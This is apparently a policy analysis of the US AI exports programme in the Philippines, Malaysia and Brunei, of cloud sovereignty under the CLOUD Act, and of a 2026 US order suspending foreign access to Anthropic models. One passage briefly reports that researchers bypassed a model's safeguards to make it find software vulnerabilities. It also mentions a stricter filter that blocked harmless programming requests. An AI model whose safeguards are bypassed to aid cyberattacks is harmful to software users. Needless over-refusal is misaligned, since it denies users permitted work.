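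The order lists the legal powers that each agency can use. The Export-Import Bank can lend to a foreign buyer of American goods, or guarantee a commercial bank's loan to one. The Development Finance Corporation can take a share in a project, lend alongside others, guarantee credit and sell political risk insurance, which pays out if, for example, a government seizes a data centre. The Trade and Development Agency works at an earlier stage, paying for technical help and for studies of whether a project is feasible. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee under the secretary of state, is supposed to coordinate them.

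The order created no new fund. A package on the menu gets a priority referral, but each agency still applies its usual rules and can refuse. A Philippine ministry that chose a package from the menu might get a loan sooner, but it would still have to qualify for the loan and repay it.

#### The licence and the contract

Some packages contain chips that need an export licence. Sellers apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which, like the ITA, is part of the Commerce Department, so the same department promotes the sale and decides whether to allow it. Applications for approved packages get priority, but a licence is not guaranteed. In Malaysia and the other countries that BIS added to its licensing rules in November, chips for companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the companies report on them, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*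 (2026). An American cloud company can therefore avoid a licensing delay that a Malaysian competitor would face.

Finally, the buyer signs a contract with the companies. A consortium on the menu has no exclusive right to a market, and US officials can still support a rival consortium or a company outside the programme.

No Southeast Asian project had time to go through all these steps before Trump's visit. Commerce published its choice of packages on 16 November, and the White House announced the Philippine, Malaysian and Brunei projects on 18 November. Two days is too short to choose a national cloud, so the talks behind those projects must have started before the packages were published.

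### SI SPARK and the Quad accelerator

The United States has a separate initiative for the region called US-ASEAN SI SPARK. Neither the executive order nor the April rules mention it, and the exports programme's published terms do not specify SPARK's budget, which agency manages it, who can apply, or whether a government has to buy American systems to benefit. SPARK could be a fund, a training scheme or a new label for existing help, so governments should not plan around it until Washington supplies those details.

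More is known about the Quad's offer. The foreign ministers of the United States, India, Japan and Australia met in the US state of Georgia on 31 October and declared their "intent to provide" over $85 million in technical and financial assistance for access to "trusted AI" in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Tribune's *Quad unveils $85 million trusted AI initiative*. "Trusted" is the usual diplomatic word for technology that does not come from China. Part of the assistance would go through a Quad AI Accelerator, which is a channel for assistance rather than a chip.

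The Straits Times' *Trump makes AI push with Quad leaders as China rivalry grows* reports that Trump met the other three leaders in Manila on 17 November and announced that the group was launching the accelerator and spending the money. He wanted the technology's future "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests". Three days later, at the Washington news conference that Rainey reported, Trump said the US would play a limited part in the project.

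A limit on the American part matters because the United States has the most to contribute. Japan, India and Australia can pay for training and advice, but they don't control the leading American chips and models. The $85 million is also a modest sum. Split equally among the 11 ASEAN states, it would give each less than $8 million, and the Indo-Pacific includes many other countries. The full amount could pay for courses, studies and trials, but it would cover less than a tenth of the cost of the data centre in Brunei.

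The four countries' export credit agencies, which finance sales abroad, may be more useful. They planned to meet in Tokyo on 18 November to look for ways to work together. A Japanese loan for a project with American chips would bring in far more money than the accelerator can.

### Is the programme worth having?

William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce who heads the International Trade Administration (ITA), argued in the Commerce Department's March announcement that the United States will keep its lead in AI only if it can sell the technology to friendly countries. In the ITA's statement on the call for proposals, he added that the programme would support well-paid American jobs. The executive order puts more weight on standards. A country whose officials have written their security rules around American systems will probably buy American again.

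Thomas Hardy, acting head of the Trade and Development Agency, is blunter about China. The Business Times' *Beyond tariffs, Trump’s playbook pushes US solutions for Asean needs* quotes him on "supporting Cisco or supporting Microsoft as a way to push out Huawei, ZTE". He denies that the message is "buy American or else". His agency is helping a Thai online retailer test American AI tools. This seems a sensible use of public money, since the company can find out whether the tools work before committing to them.

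Palau, a Pacific island state of fewer than 20,000 people, shows that replacing a Chinese supplier is possible but can take years. Its national telecoms company began removing Huawei equipment in 2021 with an American grant. In early 2026 it was still rebuilding the network with equipment from the United States and its allies.

The main objection is that the programme may help companies do what they would have done anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it as a tool of foreign policy instead of a way to approve deals the industry would pursue regardless. There is plenty of evidence for their worry in Southeast Asia, where hyperscalers were already investing heavily before Commerce approved any packages. In October 2025, days after the programme's launch, Malaysian companies committed to buying about $150 billion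 of American chips, aerospace products and data centre equipment over five years, though Mintz warns that many of the agreements from that trip were not binding. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If a company like that gets a public loan guarantee to expand into another country, taxpayers take on some of the risk of a sale it could probably have made alone.

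The April rules partly anticipate this. Proposals have a stronger case if they are for markets where customers are choosing between American technology and a rival's, and where American help could decide the outcome. That is the right test, and a proposal for a poorer country with a cheap Chinese offer would pass it more easily than one for Qatar. But Commerce can approve packages for any market, so the test only works if officials choose to apply it.

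The buyer risks being locked in to one supplier. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded its cloud market investigation in July 2025 and found that technical obstacles and charges for moving data out made it hard for customers to switch providers. A government that takes all five layers from one consortium could face those obstacles at every layer. It can partly protect itself by buying only the layers it needs, or by insisting on an open-weight model that it can move to other machines.

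It is also unclear how many customers want a bundle. Large organisations usually have some of the layers already and replace them at different times. Qatar's deal was for chips, and Commerce's decision to let on-demand consortia sell separate layers suggests that it expects other customers to want only some layers too. Pre-set consortia could include letters from interested buyers in their proposals, but these were optional. The 78 applications show that American companies want their government's help in selling abroad, but they don't measure demand from buyers.

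## What the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei agreed to

The White House listed six AI commitments in its fact sheet of 18 November, counting a vague Philippine promise about "critical technologies". Only one is a contract, a $37 million order from the Philippine defence department. The other five are plans at various stages, and the fact sheet's verbs are the best guide to how far each has got. Tulsa Today reprints the text.

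### From intention to contract

A large government purchase often begins with a stated intention, in which one party announces a plan it can usually drop without owing anything. In an agreement to cooperate, two parties agree only to work on something together, often with no price, supplier or deadline. A tender award means the buyer has picked a winner from the companies that bid for a defined job. Only a signed contract obliges the supplier to deliver and the buyer to pay, and many projects never reach that stage.

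A recent Philippine tender shows how much detail the later stages need. Shortly before the summit, the Department of Information and Communications Technology invited bids for a year of cloud and identity-checking services for the national ID, according to Biometric Update's *Philippines launches $7.8M tender for national digital ID infrastructure*. The 199-page tender document set a ceiling of 496.3 million pesos (about $7.8 million), divided among five components. The service had to work 99.5 per cent of the time, which allows about 44 hours of failure a year, and bids were due by 9 November. The ID project is separate from the American offer and far smaller, but it is much closer to a working service than either sovereign cloud the White House announced.

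| Item | The White House's words | Kind of commitment | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine sovereign cloud | "agreed to partner" | Agreement to cooperate | None |
| Philippine critical technologies | "committed to improving cooperation" | Agreement to cooperate | None |
| Philippine defence mission support | "announced a $37 million contract" | Signed contract | $37 million |
| Philippine defence cloud | "committed to work with" US providers | Stated intention | $63 million |
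| Malaysian government cloud | a US consortium "will develop" it | Agreement to cooperate | None |
| Brunei's Rimba Data Centre | "intends to award" | Stated intention | Nearly $1 billion |

Two of these placings are open to argument. "Committed" is a stronger word than "intends", but the Philippine defence department has not said which companies it is committed to, so it is hard to see who could hold it to the promise. The White House's wording on Malaysia suggests that someone has already chosen a builder, but Malaysia is placed lower here because its own account does not suggest this.

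None of the six is a tender award. Brunei comes closest, since it has a tender and a preferred company.

### The Philippines

The United States and the Philippines agreed to work together to supply the Philippines' sovereign cloud with American technology through the SI Exports Program. The White House gave no price, supplier or timetable, and did not say which ministries would use the cloud or whether the Philippines would own the machines.

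The Philippine side has said less. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s office said his talks with Trump produced an understanding on economic cooperation, particularly energy and food security. Daily Tribune's *Trump touts 'biggest' trade deal with Philippines, but details remain unclear* (2026) adds that the talks covered nuclear energy and defence, but doesn't mention a cloud. The palace said trade officials would now turn the commitments into "concrete initiatives".

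In a radio interview on 19 November, Jose Manuel Romualdez, the Philippine ambassador in Washington, said of Trump's offer to supply food and energy, "There are really no details yet. It's just generalities for now," according to *No terms yet in Trump's 'biggest trade deal' with the Philippines* (2026). He also said "No data center is being discussed", but he was talking about Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals, after a week of protests against an agreement that Marcos and Trump were expected to sign. He said the two countries had a manufacturing hub in mind under Pax Silica. The government cloud in the White House's announcement is a different project and could run in existing data centres, so his remark doesn't rule it out.

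Using American AI would not be much of a change for Philippine officials. In June 2026 the department that runs the ID tender expanded a multi-year agreement with Google Cloud, under which more than 50,000 public servants could already use Google's Gemini Enterprise. The department planned to extend Gemini and Google's office software to over 200,000 within 18 months, according to Verdict's *Philippines DICT taps Google Cloud for enterprise AI in government*. It also planned to build AI agents that could answer citizens in local languages, book visits to health centres and explain disaster aid. About 56 other government agencies had joined a cyber-defence scheme that uses Google's tools. If the November agreement adds anything, it will be more Philippine control over the system than an ordinary cloud subscription gives, though neither government has explained how much more.

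#### The two defence items

The $37 million contract is for what the White House calls "SI-enabled mission support". The phrase could cover planning an operation, tracking supplies or sorting surveillance images, and the White House did not say which. It said the contract would improve interoperability, the ability of two countries' armed forces to share information and work together. As Stan points out, the White House did not name the supplier, describing it only as "a U.S. firm".

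The $63 million project would modernise the defence department's cloud so that it can run AI. The suppliers are again unnamed, described only as "trusted U.S. technology providers". IBTimes UK's *Trump Secures Over $17 Billion in Asia Deals During Philippines Visit* (2026) calls the project a pledge, which seems right. Armed forces often have good reasons not to name their suppliers, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the money buys or whether the contract was new in November.

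The White House gave American job figures for both items, 140 for the contract and more than 200 for the cloud. That is roughly one job for every $260,000 to $315,000 of sales, compared with one for every $255,000 for the aircraft order in the same fact sheet. Officials probably calculated the job figures from the prices, so the figures aren't evidence that anyone has planned the work in detail.

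### Malaysia

The US and Malaysian governments announced the same project on the same day but described it differently. According to the White House, Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim announced that a US consortium would develop a sovereign cloud for the Malaysian government, with help in arranging it from US-ASEAN SI SPARK, a US regional initiative whose details are still somewhat unclear.

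The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the country's communications regulator, described a Malaysian project that American companies might join. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports its statement, which speaks of the "potential participation" of US technology firms. Malaysia will decide how to design the cloud, how to buy it and who will operate it, and says that the data will stay in the country under Malaysian law and control. Before an American company can take part, it must:

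- go through Malaysia's procurement process and comply with its laws
- meet the project's technical and security requirements
- conclude the relevant agreements.

The two accounts are compatible only if "will develop" means "hopes to develop". Washington may well have a group of companies ready, and Malaysia may well hire them, but according to the MCMC, Malaysia has not yet chosen anyone for the job.

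The Malaysian version deserves more weight, because Malaysia is the buyer and its procurement rules decide who gets the work. Both governments were choosing their words for voters at home. The White House had reason to present the project as a sale, since its document was about deals for American workers. Anwar's government has promoted the cloud as protection from foreign laws and would not want to announce that foreigners were building it. But the MCMC listed specific conditions that a bidder would have to meet, while the White House did not name the consortium.

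News reports have blurred the difference. *Trump unveils $17 billion of Southeast Asia deals for US firms*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says a US consortium "will help" Malaysia develop the cloud and cites the regulator's statement in the same sentence. A reader could easily conclude that Malaysia had confirmed the consortium.

As recently as September, Malaysia was seriously considering AI chips from China's Huawei as the backbone of the same cloud project, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. One of them said the government regarded the choice as purely commercial. Anwar's administration was also encouraging Malaysian telecoms companies to propose wider AI systems with foreign partners. A Malaysian company could therefore lead the project and buy American chips or software for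 it, which would fit the MCMC's word "participation" much better than the White House's "develop". The MCMC's statement also doesn't rule out Huawei.

#### The 2 billion ringgit and the $50 million

Well before Trump's visit, Anwar's government had set aside 2 billion ringgit (about $486 million) for the cloud in Malaysia's 2026 budget. The White House put no price on the Malaysian project, but if American companies won all of the budgeted money, the sale would be almost five times the size of the two Philippine defence items combined.

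The United States has offered $50 million towards Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud initiative. The figure comes from the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission and does not appear in the White House's announcement. The Business Times calls the money "support", while Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026), a Dow Jones report, calls it "financing" and says the US would also provide technical assistance and training. Neither report makes clear whether the $50 million is a grant or a loan. "Financing" slightly suggests a loan, but governments use the word for both. The main US military aid programme, Foreign Military Financing, for instance, provides both grants and loans.

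A grant of $50 million would pay for about a tenth of the budgeted cost, whereas a loan would only let Malaysia's government pay later. Either could come with a requirement to buy American equipment, which would make the money in effect a discount on American products. The offer is only a stated intention, since the MCMC said that the US had "indicated" that it meant to provide the money. Malaysia can cover the budgeted cost without the US money.

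### Brunei

Unified National Networks, the state-owned company that runs Brunei's telecoms network, intends to award the tender for the Rimba Data Centre to Vertiv, an American maker of power and cooling equipment for data centres. It also intends to buy the whole "nearly $1 billion build-out" from US vendors.

"Intends to award" normally means the buyer has received bids and has a preferred bidder. The two sides may still have to settle the price, the delivery dates and who pays if something goes wrong, and the buyer can usually withdraw until the contract is signed.

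Vertiv might not receive the whole $1 billion, because the White House's wording allows for other American suppliers. The wording also doesn't specify how much would go to the building, the electrical equipment and the computers. That split greatly affects what Brunei gets, because AI chips can cost more than the building that houses them.

#### Why a data centre is not yet a cloud

The Malaysian company YTL Power has data centres in Johor that provide space, electricity, cooling and network connections, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Customers bring and run their own servers, an arrangement the industry calls co-location.

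To turn such a building into a cloud, someone has to install servers and chips, then add software that divides the machines among many users and keeps each user's data separate. The cloud also needs accounts, security, backups and engineers on call at night. Power and cooling, Vertiv's usual business, have to be in place first.

A data centre's owner may know little about what the machines inside are doing. The same Business Times article cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the blacklisted company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips at a YTL data centre for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. YTL says it is "completely untrue" that its data centres helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers.

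In Brunei, only the building's owner and its likely main supplier are public. The White House did not say who would own the chips, which company would run a cloud on them or who the customers would be. Brunei's ministries could hardly use all the capacity of a billion-dollar AI data centre, so Unified National Networks will probably need foreign tenants. The White House did not announce a Bruneian government cloud, though it calls Rimba the country's largest-ever development of "SI infrastructure", which may be true.

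### What is in the $17 billion

The White House claimed "over $17 billion" for the trip. The three AI items with a price total about $1.1 billion, or roughly 6 per cent of that. The Philippine Airlines order makes up about 70 per cent, and the one signed AI contract about 0.2 per cent.

These percentages assume that the White House counted the AI items in its total, which the fact sheet doesn't confirm. The priced items in the fact sheet add up to about $19 billion, or about $17.9 billion without the three AI items, so officials could have reached "over $17 billion" without counting any AI. They could also have included all the AI and left out something else, such as part of the $2 billion Indonesian coal project, which is still under negotiation. The fact sheet gives no price for the Malaysian cloud or the Philippine sovereign cloud, so neither added to the total unless officials used an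 unpublished figure.

Some of the money may be counted twice. The United States plans to use $400 million of military financing for the Philippine armed forces, partly on "command and control", the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. The Philippines might pay for its defence cloud out of that money. The total also seems to include loans that the Philippines would have to repay, and a battery-materials deal between Japan's Panasonic and an American supplier.

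The largest item, Philippine Airlines' aircraft order, did not result from Trump's trip either. The airline announced its plan to buy the aircraft in July and formalised the agreements on 10 November, a week before Trump spoke in Manila, according to IBTimes UK. The "up to 20" figure covers 15 Boeing 787s on order and options for five more, which the airline may not use. The order is still much firmer than anything on the AI list except the $37 million contract.

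### Since the summit

The Philippines has more or less agreed to use American cloud technology, though the agreement includes no supplier or price. Malaysia has not yet agreed to use it. It has agreed to let American companies compete for a part in its cloud, and it would like the US government's $50 million.

Malaysia's talks with Washington since then have been about chips. Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said on 25 November that the trade ministry was discussing the new American restrictions and expected to find common ground, and that "we will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The day before, the trade ministry had promised to act against anyone who broke the law, and the country's investment agency was preparing to tell data centre operators to shut out the companies that Washington had just blacklisted.

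Malaysia has much more at stake in those talks than the government's sovereign cloud. In the first nine months of 2026 the country approved 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud services, about 60 times the sovereign cloud's budget. Much of that investment depends on American chips. Malaysia's procurement officials may want to choose a cloud provider on commercial grounds alone, but their colleagues negotiating over the chips have a strong reason to prefer an American bidder.

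Since 30 November, American companies have also been able to apply as an on-demand consortium for the Malaysian or Philippine cloud. They would still need a contract from that country's government.

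## What makes a cloud sovereign

Malaysia could hire an American company to build its government cloud and still call the cloud sovereign. Whether the name would fit depends on what Malaysia means by it, because buyers and sellers use the word for at least four different things:

- location, meaning the country where the data sit
- law, meaning which governments can compel someone to disclose the data
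- operation, meaning who runs the system and holds the encryption keys, the secret numbers that make scrambled data readable again
- supply, meaning whether a foreign company or government can cut off chips, software updates or AI models.

A cloud can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Servers in Johor meet the location criterion even if a company in Seattle runs them, and a ministry that holds its own encryption keys can still be cut off from new chips. Location is the easiest criterion to promise and check, but location alone does little to protect the data.

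Malaysia's government has worried mostly about law. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil said in September 2025 that it was studying the US CLOUD Act as part of a review of cloud security (The Vibes, *Govt reviewing cloud security and data sovereignty*, 2025). He also said the planned sovereign AI cloud would protect information covered by the Official Secrets Act (The Sun Malaysia, *MCMC to implement PM’s directive on data security with Sovereign AI Cloud*, 2025). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described a broader aim in his budget speech of 9 October 2026, which was to keep citizens' data and the country's strategic information under Malaysian control (The Rakyat Post, *Budget 2027*, 2026).

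### Why storage abroad does not defeat a US order

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, came out of a drugs case in which US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant in 2013 for a customer's emails, stored on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant did not cover data stored abroad, and an appeals court agreed. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was still considering the case, Congress settled the question by passing the Act.

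The Act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. It binds companies that provide communications, storage or computing services and come under US jurisdiction, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google plainly do. A foreign company can also come under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States, so the Act could apply to a Malaysian cloud company with American customers.

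Possession means the company has the data, and custody means it is looking after them for someone else. Control is broader. US courts generally count a legal right to obtain the data, and some also count the practical ability to get them. An American parent usually has control over what its subsidiary stores, so a US court can usually order the parent to hand over files held by a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

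A US order therefore binds the company wherever its servers are. Suppose a judge in Virginia issues a warrant for an account stored in Johor. The provider's staff in the United States log in, copy the files and send them to the prosecutors. No American official has to enter Malaysia or ask its government, and the court can forbid the provider from telling the customer.

Under the CLOUD Act, prosecutors normally need a warrant to read someone's files, which they get by persuading a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime. The provider can object that the warrant is too broad or legally defective. If the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, the provider also has 14 days to object that disclosure could break a foreign country's law. But this objection covers only the laws of countries that have a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington, and at the start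 of 2026 only Britain and Australia had one in force.

For a Malaysian ministry's files, the provider would have to fall back on comity, an older doctrine under which a US court weighs American interests against the other country's. The court can still order disclosure. The provider would then have to break either American or Malaysian law, and most of its business is probably in America.

A criminal warrant for a ministry's files looks like a remote risk. Amazon says that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should, where practical, ask an organisation for its data before going to its cloud provider.

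Espionage is the more likely threat to state secrets. Since 2008, US intelligence agencies have used a separate law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without individual warrants. Companies can publish very little about the orders they receive under Section 702, so their published record is less reassuring about espionage.

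### Malaysia's conditions for its cloud

The MCMC is keeping the cloud in Malaysia and under Malaysian law, and has said that the infrastructure and data will remain in the country's "possession, custody and control". That wording almost certainly comes from the CLOUD Act, which has "or" instead of "and".

A US order works if the provider has any one of the three. Malaysia can have all three while the provider still has one, because two parties can control the same file. The condition, as The Business Times reports it, does not require Malaysia's control to be exclusive. It would protect the data much more if the tender also required that no foreign company be able to reach the data. Without that requirement, an American operator could meet the condition and still be subject to a US order.

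Malaysia's conditions on the cloud's location are as strong as they could be. Its legal conditions are weaker, because an American company is still bound by American law even if its cloud is under Malaysian law. A US court deciding whether to order disclosure need not give much weight to a contract that forbids it.

The MCMC says only that Malaysia will decide the operating arrangements. Existing government rules are more specific. *Gobind*, an article on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET, summarises a parliamentary reply in which Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo described them. Agencies may keep confidential and restricted data only in private or hybrid clouds inside the country, and may use foreign clouds only for open, non-sensitive data. They must encrypt data in storage and in transit, with keys that the government owns and controls. AI suppliers may not train their models on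 government data and must delete it after processing. If Malaysia applies these rules to the new cloud, files stored there will be well protected.

The reported conditions do not cover supply. An American company could meet them all and later stop sending updates or withdraw a model. Chips are an immediate concern, since the new US licence requirement took effect the day after the MCMC's statement.

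For the Philippine cloud, neither government has published conditions that anyone could test in this way.

### One ministry's records under three designs

A welfare ministry in Kuala Lumpur might want to store two million case files safely and have an AI model summarise them for its caseworkers.

#### An American company's ordinary cloud region

A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs in one area. Amazon opened one in Malaysia in 2024 and Microsoft in 2025. A ministry can open an account, choose the Malaysian region and upload its files. The files stay in the country, and a large, experienced security team looks after the machines. But the company can still open the files, so a US order can require it to hand them over.

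The ministry can reduce this risk by holding the master key itself:

1. The cloud scrambles each file with a separate file key, then scrambles the file key with the master key.
2. The master key never leaves a device in the ministry's own building.
3. When a caseworker opens a file, the cloud sends the scrambled file key to the device, which unscrambles it and sends it back.
4. The cloud opens the file in its working memory, does the job and discards the file key.

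If a US judge orders a cloud company to hand over an archive it has no key for, prosecutors get encrypted files, and the CLOUD Act does not oblige the company to decrypt them. The protection is weakest when an AI model summarises the archive, because an ordinary model can't summarise encrypted text. While the model works, the readable file is in the memory of machines that the company runs, and the company could in principle copy it.

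Confidential computing, available on some newer chips, keeps data encrypted in memory too and lets the customer check which software is running. This makes the data much harder to copy, but the ministry then has to trust the chip's designer, which is usually American. Holding the key also adds a risk, because the ministry can't recover its files if it loses the key.

#### A local operator with American software

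In this arrangement, a Malaysian company licenses an American company's cloud software, installs it on servers in Malaysia and runs it with its own staff. The American company supplies updates but cannot log in. A US order to the American company would produce almost nothing, because it doesn't hold the customers' data. The Malaysian company would need to have little business in the United States, or it could receive an order itself.

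The ministry still depends on the American supplier. An update could contain a hidden way in, and checking millions of lines of code for one is hard. If the updates stop, well-designed software keeps running for a while, but attackers keep finding holes that nobody fixes.

The AI model can also undo much of the benefit. If it runs only in its developer's cloud, summarizing a case file means sending it to an American company's machines, which brings back the legal risk. Since 2025, Google has offered versions of its Gemini models that run on a customer's own premises. This avoids sending the files out, but the customer still depends on Google for new versions.

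#### Its own servers and an open-weight model

The ministry could also buy servers and run a downloaded model on them. A cloud company would not hold the files, so it could not be ordered to hand them over under the CLOUD Act. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the developer cannot withdraw the model either.

The ministry can keep using its copy of the model, but it has no right to later versions. The developer may stop publishing its models, and the best open-weight models are already some months behind the best closed ones. The servers will need new chips in a few years. The ministry also has to secure its own servers, and a small IT department could easily let ordinary criminals steal files that Amazon would never have handed to a court. For welfare records, as opposed to state secrets, theft is probably the biggest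 of these risks.

| Risk | American company's region | Local operator, American software | Own servers, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to disclose files | Remains, but ministry-held keys protect stored files | Small, unless the model runs in an American cloud | None through a cloud provider |
| Developer withdraws the AI model | Remains | Remains for closed models | None for the copy in use |
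| Software updates stop | Remains | Remains, with a delay | Smaller, but chips need updates too |
| New chips are hard to get | Smallest | Remains | Remains |
| Local staff make security mistakes | Smallest | Larger | Largest |

American cloud companies can avoid the new chip licences, so the ministry has to give up some security of supply to get better legal protection. A sensible ministry would probably mix the designs, keeping public information in the ordinary region and the most sensitive files on its own machines. Malaysia's rules on classified data already favour this approach.

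### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, the worry that Washington might switch off an AI model was mostly hypothetical. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for cyber-defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

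Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Ashish Tandon, head of the Indian security company Indusface, said in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that a technology in daily use was gone "inside ninety minutes".

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that weaker models on the market could find the same flaws. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both positions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts murky.

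#### What foreign customers lost

In Anthropic's apps, new conversations moved to the user's default model or to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. Conversations already running on Fable 5 ended in an error, as did requests from other companies' software that specified the model, according to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). A ministry whose staff chatted with the model would barely have noticed, but any ministry program that called Fable 5 automatically would have been broken until somebody changed the setting.

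The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been available to customers for only three days and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order against a model that a government had relied on for two years would have done far more damage.

Everyone lost access, but some Americans got it back sooner. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Foreign partners, which may have included Indian government agencies, had to wait. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that some Indian agencies had recently received access to the Mythos model.

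The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model came back first on Anthropic's own services, while customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there. It also came back with a stricter filter, which blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Both details matter to a government buyer, and foreign customers had no say in the order of restoration or the filter.

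#### Could it happen again?

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. The Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the department has often used such letters to block semiconductor exports to China. But the models never left the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that foreign customers can use the model's capabilities but never possess the model itself.

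Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over a network. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to such use. One Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that if the government does have this power, it could use it to control a wide range of AI cloud services.

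A foreign ministry can't take much comfort from the legal doubts about the order, because Anthropic disagreed with it and still obeyed it the same day, as most companies would. The letter that lifted the controls gave customers no protection. It didn't specify when the government might impose them again, and it promised no notice or hearing, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*.

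Since then, Washington has begun acting before models come out. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the restriction lasted two weeks, and the criteria for choosing the partners were not published.

The administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing new models in early August and kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed several things outsiders could not tell about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Malaysia and the Philippines would need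 an answer before relying on the newest American models, but the White House gave none when it announced their clouds.

Anthropic has since drafted a bill that would let only a federal judge in Washington suspend a model, and only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Such a law would make another sudden withdrawal less likely, but foreign customers would still depend on an American court.

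### Can an American-built cloud be sovereign?

Critics of American "sovereign" clouds make an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A cloud is sovereign only if no foreign government can obtain its data or stop its service.
2. The US government can order American companies to disclose data they control and to stop supplying foreigners.
3. An American-built cloud leaves an American company in control of the data, or of something the cloud needs to keep running.
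4. So the US government can obtain the data or stop the service, and the cloud is not sovereign.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the second premise mostly is. American companies accept that they must disclose data they control, and in June the government showed that it could stop the supply of a model in practice, whatever the courts eventually decide about its legal power. Providers and governments have mostly responded to the other two premises.

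#### Does an American company keep control?

Equinix is an American company with data centres in Kuala Lumpur and Johor. Its Malaysian managing director, Cheam Tat Inn, told The Sun Malaysia that Equinix does not "own, manage or access customer data", and that the data's owner would decide how to respond to any request from a foreign body. This is a fair reply from a company that rents out space and power for other people's servers, but it doesn't help a company that runs the cloud itself.

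European governments have examined this question more thoroughly because they have been buying sovereign clouds for longer. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Microsoft already stored the data in Europe, so his answer is some of the clearest evidence that storing data locally is not enough to make a cloud sovereign.

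Amazon has gone further than local storage. In January 2026 it opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg, with separate infrastructure, a German parent company for the European operation and staff who live in the EU. Amazon says the service could keep running if it lost its connection to the rest of the world, and that approved European staff would have a copy of the source code in an emergency. These are serious protections against a cut-off, but Amazon still owns the entire operation, so a US court could well find that it controls the data. The company's best defence would be that its systems prevent staff from reading that data.

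France has tried the local-operator design with S3NS, which runs a cloud on Google's technology and is controlled by the French defence company Thales. In December 2025 France's cybersecurity agency granted it SecNumCloud, the country's toughest cloud certification, which limits non-European ownership and requires protection from non-European law. By certifying it, the agency accepted that a cloud built on American software can be out of reach of American disclosure orders. The third premise is therefore false, with respect to data, for at least one working cloud.

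It holds up much better for supply. S3NS needs Google's updates, and no certificate can oblige Google to send them if the US government forbids it. In 2025, Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

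#### What a contract can add

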